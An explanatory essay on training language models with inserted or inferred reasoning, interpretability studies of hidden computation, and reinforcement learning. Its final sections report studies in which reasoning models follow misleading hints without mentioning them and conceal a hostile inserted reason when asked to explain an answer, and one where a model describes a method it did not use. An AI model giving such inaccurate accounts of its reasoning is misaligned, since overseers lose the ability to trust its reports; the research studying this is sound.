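Over five training runs, this imitator learned much faster than one trained only on actions and succeeded more often at the end. A nearly identical network trained without the first term also did worse, so the larger network doesn't explain the improvement. The advantage grew on levels longer or more complicated than those in training. When Hu and Clune replaced the imitator's thoughts with the solver's, it solved almost every level, so most of its remaining failures came from bad plans rather than poor execution.

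In tests, an early version of the imitator kept switching between wrong plans without trying anything new. It had always received the solver's correct thoughts during training, and Hu and Clune concluded that it had never had to recover from a wrong one. They fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the imitator's own during training. A model that learns only from polished arguments may also struggle to recover from wrong thoughts.

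The solver's states determined its actions, so the imitator was undoubtedly learning the true steps. It is harder to be sure of this with people. Hu and Clune hoped to use online videos in which people talk while they play games or do other tasks. Thinking aloud is more reliable than explaining afterwards, but people who make videos are also talking to an audience.

### Recording a search, dead ends included

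Qin and colleagues, whose models learned CountDown and Sudoku from a search program's records, also measured how closely the models copied the program. In CountDown, the program tried one possibility after another and used a rule of thumb to discard unpromising ones, so it sometimes discarded the right path. It solved 57% of 500,000 games. A model trained on its full records solved 51% of 200 new games and tended to make more mistakes on the games where the program had made more.

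Increasing this model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, because it was already close to the limit set by the program it was copying. The model trained only on solutions had no such limit and kept improving with size.

Training on better records, with one step removed, raised the number of games solved from 102 to 124 out of 200. The new model solved 83 of the 102 games that the original had solved. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also raised the score, but not above that of the model trained on solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the original model's score to nearly 70%, well above that of the program it had learned from, without any new practice games.

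In Sudoku, the search program solved 98% of the boards, so models had far more to gain from copying it, and larger models copied it better. The depth of the search seems to matter too. A four-number game of CountDown takes only three operations, while the Sudoku boards had 50 to 60 cells to fill. When Qin and colleagues joined two CountDown games into one longer game, the search-trained model nearly caught up with the solutions-only model and sometimes beat it. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku board, the search-trained model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, though the results for a smaller model were unclear. Recorded searches therefore seem most useful when the search works well and the problem is too deep to solve with a few guesses.

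### Inferring thoughts from finished text

Most authors left no such record. An early way to fill the gap was STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. A model answers questions and writes out its reasoning, then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. If it gets a question wrong, it is given the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads there. The process repeats with the improved model.

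STaR needs questions with known answers, but Quiet-STaR (2024) extended the idea to ordinary text. The model generates short thoughts as it reads, and reinforcement learning favours the thoughts that help it predict the words that follow.

Ruan and colleagues instead added thoughts to the training data before training. With X for a document and Z for the latent thoughts behind it, they model the two together:

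p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z)

They first split each document into chunks of about eight sentences. They then gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, each chunk along with the three before it, and had it generate the background knowledge and reasoning that seemed to be missing. For example, one web page told readers to centre their data before looking for the directions in which it varies most, and the model added the explanation that uncentred data would skew the result.

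They then put each thought either before or after its chunk, depending on a coin toss. If the thought comes first, the model learns to think and then write, which corresponds to p(Z, X). If the thought comes second, the model learns to infer thoughts from text, which corresponds to q(Z | X). A single language model can learn both because both use ordinary next-token training.

The test used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with little previous training in mathematics. Each version trained on 8 billion tokens. The one labelled "new text" trained on no text twice, and the others used or adapted the same 480 million tokens of web pages about mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems).

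| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.74 | 5.76 |
| New text | 11.18 | 13.27 |
| Paraphrases | 11.06 | 12.43 |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.36 | 21.08 |
| Text with latent thoughts | 25.38 | 33.59 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.38 | 20.17 |
| Latent thoughts, but reasoning as ordinary text in the test | 20.34 | 22.97 |

Training with latent thoughts more than doubled the model's MATH score compared with training on nearly 17 times as much original text. The last two rows show variations on the method. One no longer placed the thoughts next to the text they explained. The other kept training the same but made the model reason in ordinary text during the test, without the markers that had set thoughts apart.

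Ruan and colleagues take these variations as evidence that most of the benefit comes from pairing thoughts with text and keeping them separate. The MATH scores only partly support this, since thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks still gave about 85% of the improvement over repeated text. On GSM8K, the same mixture gave about half of the improvement, so the pairing mattered more there.

GPT-4o-mini is also a much stronger model than TinyLlama, so some of the improvement probably came from TinyLlama learning to imitate its mathematics. GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases with added reasoning too, and these used slightly more generated text than the latent thoughts. The paraphrases raised the MATH score by 13.6 points over repeated text, and latent thoughts raised it another 6. Those 6 points are better evidence for the method than the full 19.6.

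### Letting a model improve its own thoughts

To depend less on a stronger model, Ruan and colleagues had TinyLlama write most of the thoughts itself. To get it started, they trained it on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. They then had the model write thoughts for a larger set of documents, trained a new model on those documents with the thoughts added, and repeated these two steps. This is an expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit a model with hidden variables by alternately estimating the variables and refitting the model.

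A model that trains on its own guesses might only confirm its mistakes, so the loop includes a selection step. For each chunk, the model proposes four thoughts and gives each one a weight:

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

It then picks one thought at random, with probability proportional to its weight. A thought gets a high weight if it would have been likely before anyone saw the text and it makes the text likely. Dividing by q(Z | X) lowers the weight of thoughts that the model proposes too readily once it has seen the text.

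Suppose a page asks for the larger of two consecutive square numbers that differ by 35, and gives the answer as 324. One proposed thought works through the algebra, and another just states that the answer is 324. With invented but reasonable probabilities, the algebra might score 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.2 = 0.09, and the bare answer 0.001 × 0.95 / 0.3 ≈ 0.003. The bare answer makes the text slightly more predictable (0.95 vs. 0.9), but hardly anyone would think it before solving the problem (0.001 vs. 0.02). The model is therefore about 28 times as likely to choose the algebra.

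With more proposals, the distribution of the chosen thoughts comes closer to p(Z | X), the model's distribution over thoughts that could have led to the text. If q(Z | X) already equaled p(Z | X), every thought would have the same weight, p(X), and choosing between them by weight would change nothing. The weighting therefore makes the sampled thoughts more consistent with the model's other probabilities, but it doesn't test whether they match what the author thought.

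The loop improved the model. Ruan and colleagues kept the documents fixed and retrained from the original TinyLlama each time, so that only the thoughts changed. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and then levelled off, but scores measured after fine-tuning on MATH's training problems also rose in the fourth round. The models did better than models trained on the original text alone, whether those models had the same total amount of training or the same number of passes through the documents. Choosing from more proposals, up to eight, also helped.

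GSM8K was an exception. When the model was given only a few worked examples in the prompt, its scores fell from round to round but stayed above those of models trained on the original text. The decline disappeared after fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues suggest that training on so much mathematical text had weakened the model's grasp of ordinary language, which word problems require.

These results make it unlikely that the whole benefit comes from copying GPT-4o-mini. But the loop never ran without its initial examples, and the largest gain in the table came from using GPT-4o-mini throughout.

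### Later versions and how much they helped

Later studies have varied who writes the thoughts and where they go.

In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tried to recreate each author's thinking as it happened, including interjections such as "Hmm" and "Aha!", and put it before the text. They generated the thoughts with an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and trained the base version of the same model on the result, so the model that generated the thoughts was no larger than the one trained on them.

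In *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, by contrast, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prompted a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to simulate an expert reading the document, then added its output to the end of the document.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues had a model with about 120 billion parameters insert thoughts at suitable points in a text.

*REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds thoughts more sparingly, at most one for every 1,000 tokens. It starts with the sentences that are hardest for a model to predict. A second model discards those that a reader couldn't infer from the earlier text, such as sentences that introduce an arbitrary name or date. For the rest, it writes thoughts that explain the connection to the earlier text, discards any that give away the next passage, and rewrites the others piece by piece. A thought stays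 only if it makes the following text easier to predict.

The table compares each method with training on ordinary text. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems.

| Study | Student model | Test | Ordinary text | With thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8B, trained from scratch | MATH | 9.1% | 21.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | 8B, trained further | MATH-500 | 8.2% | 24.3% |
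| Ishibashi and colleagues | 9B, trained further on science and maths | MMLU | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Que and colleagues | 680M, trained from scratch | MATH | 34.2% | 35.7% |

The gains range from under 2 points to about 16. The studies differ too much for the table to rank the methods, but the largest gains were in student models that were weak at mathematics and learned from models trained to reason. This is what we would expect if much of the benefit comes from the ability of the model that wrote the steps.

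Another result from Tan and colleagues fits this explanation. When they applied the same training to Qwen3-8B, which was already good at mathematics, its GSM8K score fell from 90.7% to 63.9% and its MATH-500 score from 74.9% to 57.3%. Training on ordinary text also lowered the scores, but by less. In a second phase, the model wrote its own thoughts and continued the text, and a judge model rewarded continuations that matched the original. This brought the scores almost back to their starting levels. With the weaker Llama 3 8B, the second phase raised the average over five tests from 22% to 34%.

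Wang and colleagues have some evidence that a student model does more than copy the model that wrote the thoughts it was trained on. After further training with thoughts and then fine-tuning, their 7-billion-parameter student outperformed that model on most of their ten tests. On AIME 2024, for example, the student scored 57.5% and the model that wrote the thoughts scored 53.2%. However, the student started from a capable model, which scored 50.5% with fine-tuning alone.

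Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, looked for benefits beyond mathematics. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of general web text, with 32 additions to each document written by Llama 3.1 8B. They then measured how well the models predicted new web pages that contained no added thoughts. When the additions were separate paraphrases, the models did as well as if they had trained on 1.48 times as much original text. The figure was 1.64 times when the paraphrases of each document were joined into one long text, and 1.80 times when the additions were thoughts inserted into the document.

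Paraphrases add no missing reasoning steps, so more than half of the gain from thoughts may come from training on the same content in more forms. Part of the rest comes from longer training, since models could train on thoughts for about five times as many steps as on paraphrases before they began to overfit. When Kim, Kotha and colleagues used the training settings that suited paraphrases, thoughts still helped more than paraphrases, but adding more thoughts no longer increased their advantage.

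The researchers also tested whether the students improved only because a stronger model had written their training data. If so, a more capable student should gain less, but a student five times as large gained more. The check is useful but limited, because even the larger student had only about 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the writer.

Que and colleagues found that scores rose by 0.4 to 2.1 points on all 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, but fell by 1.8 to 2.7 points on all three programming tests. They attribute the drop to the notes in plain English, which they say break up the structure of code and encourage the model to mix explanations into its programs. They trained only one model on each version of the data, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

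### Whether the inferred thoughts are the author's

All these methods can produce useful thoughts without recovering what the author thought. Many different thoughts can make the next part of a text easier to predict. The model also writes its thoughts with access to the ending. It can explain why the solution to the windmill problem begins with a line that halves the points, but the solution includes nothing about the hours that contestants spent on the convex hull.

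Optimising for predictability creates another risk, because the easiest way for a note to make a passage predictable is to reveal it. Que and colleagues checked for copying and found that only about 0.05% of the 13-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the source documents. That rules out much verbatim copying, but a note can also reveal a conclusion in other words. They had a model look for such paraphrases before the notes were rewritten, so that check could not catch any introduced by the rewriting, which favoured whatever wording best predicted the text.

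The expert's commentary that Wang and colleagues added is the clearest evidence that a method can work without recovering the author's steps. The commentary came after the document, so it couldn't have helped the model predict that document, and it wasn't meant to reconstruct the author's thoughts. It still more than doubled the MATH score. The results with unrelated chunks in the study by Ruan and colleagues also support this. Models evidently learn a lot from worked explanations, even when those explanations don't come from the document's author.

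When a missing step can be recomputed, it may be enough that a reader can check the inserted reasoning. Ishibashi and colleagues give an example from algebra, a lemma whose published proof consists only of the remark that it is immediate from the definitions. The inserted reasoning states the definitions and applies them. The proof's author may have reasoned differently or not thought about the step at all, but the inserted reasoning is still useful because a reader can check it against the lemma.

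Their legal example is more troubling. It comes from a court decision to black out information about two companies' bids for a contract, as a protective order required. The inserted thought begins with the conclusion, "I need to justify redacting information from the court decision", followed by a search for a good argument. According to the decision, all the parties had agreed on what to black out, so the judge may not have needed one. The thought also describes recalling what the protective order covers and double-checking it for exceptions, but the passage doesn't include the order, so the model that wrote the thought had nothing to check. A student model trained on such text practises reporting checks that nobody made.

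The same would happen with the doctor's archive. A model that reads "not infectious" might add the thought "the scraping showed no fungus", which would be correct for the records in this archive. But a student model trained on them would learn to invent that test result before giving its own verdict, although nobody had taken a scraping, and its verdicts would be no more accurate than before. The one advantage is that the claim is written down, so a reader can ask to see the slide.

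The filter that Que and colleagues use comes closest to separating recomputable steps from private information, because it rejects passages that depend on outside facts. It should catch an arbitrary date but would probably miss the doctor's line, since "not infectious" is a reasonable conclusion from the symptoms and nothing in the record shows that the doctor reached it another way.

To check whether a model has recovered an author's real steps, researchers need cases where they have recorded the steps and can hide them from the model. Better predictions and higher test scores can't show this. BabyAI would be an easy place to start. Researchers could remove the solver's thoughts from the recordings, have a model infer them from the actions, and compare the inferred thoughts with the originals.

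Researchers could test whether a model recovers real steps, and not just plausible ones, by recording several mathematicians thinking aloud about the same problem and then asking each for a polished solution. The model would infer the thinking behind each solution. If it recovered the real steps, its account of one mathematician's thinking should match that person's recording better than it matches the recording of someone who wrote a similar solution. Failed attempts would be the hardest to recover, because two people can write the same proof after trying different approaches that didn't work.

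Researchers could also use the recordings to test whether the difference matters for training. They could train one model on the mathematicians' recorded thoughts and another on the inferred ones, with the same solutions and the same amount of text. If the first model did better on new problems, the inferred thoughts would be missing something useful. If the two did equally well, plausible reasoning would be enough, at least in mathematics, where anyone can check the reasoning.

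## Whether training on finished text teaches the reasoning behind it

Researchers add thoughts to training data because they doubt that a model will work out enough of the missing reasoning by itself. But predicting text well may require some of that reasoning. A model that could reliably predict the next line of a new proof would have to know some mathematics, even if it had never seen anyone's rough work. Researchers disagree about how much of this reasoning a model learns from finished text, and about whether it learns to reason as the author did or finds another way to produce the same words.

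### Predicting text and writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He was replying to a common argument that a model trained to imitate human text could never become more capable than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The writer picked two primes and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factorise 8,633 to predict what comes next. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but predicting the factors amounts to breaking RSA encryption.

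Ordinary text can be demanding in the same way. The results section of a paper reports what happened in a laboratory, which the author observed but a model has to predict. An author can also spend days on a page that the model must predict one word at a time. Predicting which mistakes someone will make takes more insight than making them. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, and that a model that became very good at it would probably not think as people do.

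Prime factors are recomputable in principle, but large ones are effectively private. Training can therefore reward an ability that no model ever acquires.

Yudkowsky's critics concentrated on this gap. One accepted that predicting text can require more than human ability, but objected to the claim that it is harder than being human, because brains also predict what they will see and hear, and that task has no upper limit either. For example, physicists had to predict what an enormous number of particle collisions would look like in their detectors before they could find the Higgs boson. The critic thought it more useful to ask what a system with limited computing power will learn. Such a system won't learn to predict random slips, and the way to predict someone's systematic mistakes that takes the least computation is often to copy the process that causes them. That would make a model think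 more like a person, the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that human abilities aren't enough to do the model's task, and that he was disputing the idea that training on human text limits a model to human ability. His critics largely agreed with this narrower point.

Another critic imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games by guessing at random. The critic also asked whether a model thinks in order to predict what people would write, or does its best thinking by predicting what they would write. To test this, one could ask a model to forecast a news event directly, and then to predict how a person would reason about the event step by step. If the second forecast is better, the model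 has copied useful reasoning from people, and the reasoning helps the model for the same reason it helps them. The critic expected that predicting human reasoning would be the best way to use models for most tasks. Language models answer many questions better when they work step by step, so at least some of their ability seems to come from copying human reasoning.

Commenters also disagreed about how well a model could play chess. One expected a model trained only on human games to play like a human and lose badly to a chess engine. Another pointed out that texts often give an outcome before its causes. If game records list the winner first, a model could continue a record that lists White as the winner, and might play better than the people it learned from.

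### Where a language model gets its abilities

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says that when a language model does something skilful, he thinks the explanation is "99%" that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. During pretraining, when the next letter in the text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in the same position. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that nothing like it happens in people. People who watch someone skateboard may take it up, but only if they want to be like that person, and they may avoid it if they despise the skateboarder.

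He supports this with made-up numbers, which he thinks are plausible, for the probability that a model produces a difficult proof. The probability might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining would then account for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

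But much of that improvement would come from learning to write English and mathematical notation, since random text almost never contains a sentence. Someone who wants the proof will care more about the rise from 0.1% to 30%. So Byrnes could be right about where most of a model's behaviour comes from even if the model learned little of the reasoning behind proofs before reinforcement learning. He also accepts that his rule of thumb may fail as developers do more reinforcement learning, and that models don't always generalise as people would.

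A model's output can't show how the model produced it, so researchers have looked inside networks for the reasoning steps that the training text left out.

### Board positions from lists of moves

The best-known case uses the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip any opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, never the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move just 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that started with one of the four possible opening moves and trained a model on the rest, it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

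To test whether the model tracked the board, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 26% for probes on an untrained copy of the model. The researchers then changed the activity so that the probe's prediction for one square switched to a disc of the other colour. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using this information.

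Simpler, linear probes for black and white discs had failed, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead describes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", which a linear probe can read. Adding a single vector to the activity at each layer was enough to change a square in the model's representation of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found a similar result in seven language models, recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy.

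An Othello position can be recomputed from the moves, and these models learned to do so because it helps predict legal moves. They recovered the rules that generated the text, but the moves were random, so there was no player's reasoning to recover. A model trained on about 110,000 championship games, where the players were thinking, made illegal predictions 5% of the time, and the experiments didn't test whether it had learned any strategy.

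Even when the board position can be read from a model's internals, the model may not rely on it to learn something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tuned Othello models on small sets of artificial data in which the right answer depended only on the position. A model that relied on the position would treat any two games that reached the same position alike. The models instead tended to group positions by their legal next moves, which were all they had needed for their original task. Many different positions share the same legal moves.

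### Two ways to predict a planet

Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on simulated orbits. It predicted planets' future positions accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy for a model that already used Newton's law. Its predictions were badly wrong, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense and varied from one dataset to another.

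Part of the failure came from how the model received the positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, note that each coordinate was sorted into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin had its own symbol, unrelated to the others. The model had to learn from scratch which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave the model ordinary numbers, and they added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

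What their model learned then depended on how much of the orbit it was given. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continued the curve, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits in the 17th century. With only the most recent positions, it represented the forces, as Newton's theory does. Both methods predict the same orbits, so accurate predictions alone couldn't have shown which one the model was using. The researchers also hid the older positions because they already knew that Newton's laws don't need them. Researchers rarely have such a clear specification of an author's reasoning.

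### Chess verdicts without the search

A chess engine can give an expert judgment of a move without showing the reasoning behind it. Stockfish, a leading engine, evaluates a move by searching through many possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, producing about 15 billion scores. They trained networks to predict each score from the position and the move, without giving them any of the continuations. To play, a network picked the move with the highest predicted score.

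The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people online, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, while Stockfish reached 2713 with the same time limit it had when scoring the moves. By the standard rating formula, a player 414 points behind should score about 8% of the points in a match. The network had learned much of what the search discovers, but Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the remaining gap may take new designs or better training rather than larger networks.

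Those results don't show whether the network looks ahead internally or just recognises good-looking moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates this in Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine. Leela combines a search with a neural network that suggests moves, and the paper studies the network alone. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the network learns to match how often the search visited each possible first move. Its training data therefore contain the search's preferences but not the continuations it examined.

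Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. A simple probe of the network's activity could identify the player's best move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. The researchers then disrupted the activity on the square where that later move would end. On average, this was like cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Disrupting the most important of the unrelated squares was like cutting it to about 37%. The network was therefore using the later move to choose the first one.

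*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, although this varies a lot by position. This is some of the reasoning that the training data omitted, but the network carries it out differently from the search program. The search program simulates continuations one after another, often hundreds of them, while the network does all its computation in 15 layers.

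Look-ahead doesn't always decide the network's move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Most of them called for a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move. Its look-ahead was working normally, and when the researchers reduced its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The network had learned both to calculate and to follow a habit that usually gives the same answer, but in these puzzles the habit determined its move. A model trained on text that leaves out the author's calculations might learn the same mixture.

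### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for unwritten reasoning steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They approximated the model's calculations with a more readable network of *features*, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

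The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas were active while it produced the answer, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had worked out a step that appears in neither the question nor the answer, although it also linked Dallas to Austin more directly.

After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. The researchers had expected it to write rhyming verse one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also inserted the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. The model often restructured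 the whole sentence to end on that word.

A finished couplet doesn't show that the poet chose the rhyme first, so Claude 3.5 Haiku had acquired a planning step that its training text leaves out. This is evidence against the idea that next-token training can't teach planning, though a line of verse requires much less planning than the plot twists that worried Bachmann and Nagarajan. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The model had also been trained as an assistant after pretraining, so the experiment can't show how much of the planning came from pretraining.

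The model learned its own method for arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, one set of features estimated that the answer was near 92, while another determined that it ended in 5, because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as taught in schools.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn mental addition from sums and their answers. The schoolbook method appears in many documents, so the model had seen its steps. It learned to write them down, but used a different method when it had to answer at once. The parallel method probably suits a network better, because carrying digits takes several operations in sequence.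 The model's explanation resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who also gave a plausible account of a process they couldn't observe.

### What practice adds

A model doesn't have to get all its reasoning from human-written text. *Process vs. Product* describes how AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first trained on 30 million moves by expert players, until it could predict their moves 57% of the time. It then played thousands of games against versions of itself, using reinforcement learning to favour moves that led to wins, and went on to defeat the world champion.

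In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same idea to a language model. To make R1-Zero, it took a model that had only been pretrained and rewarded it for correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples at this stage. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck and correct its own work.

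In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues investigated where such habits come from. They used the same reinforcement learning to train two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on the number game Countdown. After training, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%. Qwen had already been more likely to check its results and to backtrack from a failed attempt before this training. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning, even if the examples reached wrong answers.

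They also found that checking and backtracking are rare in web text about mathematics. When they rewrote some of that text to include more of both, then trained Llama on it, reinforcement learning again worked about as well as it did for Qwen. Finished text therefore seems to contain too few examples of the habits that help a model learn from practice, and adding them helps for the same reason that inserted thoughts might. The experiments used one game and models with about 3 billion parameters, so larger models may pick up enough of these habits from ordinary text. Recent web text also includes the output of other AI models, so some of the checking and backtracking in it may not come from people.

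Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or draws out existing ones. In 2025, a group at Tsinghua University compared reasoning models with the base models they came from. The reasoning models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had hundreds. This suggests that training had mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally, which fits Byrnes's view. Researchers at Nvidia replied that the training had been too short. After a much longer run on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that its base model did not solve in any of its attempts.

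Part of this dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a sense it can produce any proof. This ability is useful if the model needs 1,000 attempts and a computer can check each one, but not if it needs 10⁵⁰, as in Byrnes's example before training. A base model can also reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, so counting correct final answers may exaggerate what it can do.

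### Ceilings that gave way

*Process vs. Product*, a 2023 post, argued that language models were a side track on the way to human-level intelligence because they learn from finished work and not the process behind it. When it appeared, GPT-4 had failed in all ten attempts to multiply 3,523 by 5,573. The post raised the possibility that later models would simply talk themselves through a long chain of thought, but treated it fairly sceptically.

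OpenAI's o1 did this in 2024, and reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The prediction that models trained on human text could never go beyond what people had written was therefore wrong.

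The argument about finished text has held up better than the forecast. *Process vs. Product* also said that models would need to practise tasks and get feedback, and developers of reasoning models now typically use reinforcement learning for this. It doubted that the approach would extend easily to work such as writing novels, where nobody can score a million attempts automatically. The mathematical results come from pretraining and practice together, so they don't show how well a model trained on text alone would have done.

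Some researchers doubt that these models reason at all. A 2025 paper from Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the result came from a quirk in how those models were trained, and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem.

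Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University accepts that the models work, but suspects that they usually don't learn general methods of reasoning. He thinks they do something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the text they write before answering makes a useful answer easier to retrieve from what they have learned. Models probably do some of both, since Leela's chess network, which is smaller, both looks ahead and uses learned rules of thumb. A model's proof of an open problem can't be copied from an existing proof, although the model might assemble it from familiar pieces, as mathematicians often do.

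Readers can't determine from the published record how the model found its disproof of Erdős's conjecture. OpenAI released a summary of the model's reasoning that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the original reasoning of such models private. Other researchers, and any models later trained on the published material, get a tidied account of how the model reached its result, much as readers of human mathematics do.

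### What models leave out of their own reasoning

Even the original reasoning can omit what determined an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer of a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. The table shows where the model mentioned the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
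| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In most cases, then, someone who read only the answer would not have learned about the hint. In about one case in eight, the reasoning didn't mention it either. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches. The text could mention a hint without showing that the model had followed it, or refer to the hint in words the search missed.

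Models also give false explanations when the reasoning is written down. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included Albert Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it should leave him out, either for a mild reason or because it hated humans. Across 50 such questions, this cut how often the expected name appeared from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%. When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models seldom gave the hostile reason. DeepSeek-R1 gave it 5% of the time and Qwen3-235B 18%. Qwen3-235B gave the mild reason 71% of the time, so it could report the cause but often didn't when the cause looked bad.

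The inserted sentences changed the answers, so written reasoning can have a large effect, but not all of it does. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps open models wrote had little effect on their answers to maths questions. It also reports that, on some tasks, strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. Those models presumably used the extra tokens for calculations they never put into words.

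Developers who train a new model on such reasoning will pass on its gaps. When a hint changed the answer but appeared in neither the reasoning nor the answer, the new model would see a question with a hint, reasoning that leaves it out, and a conclusion that follows it. The new model could learn to follow hints without mentioning them.
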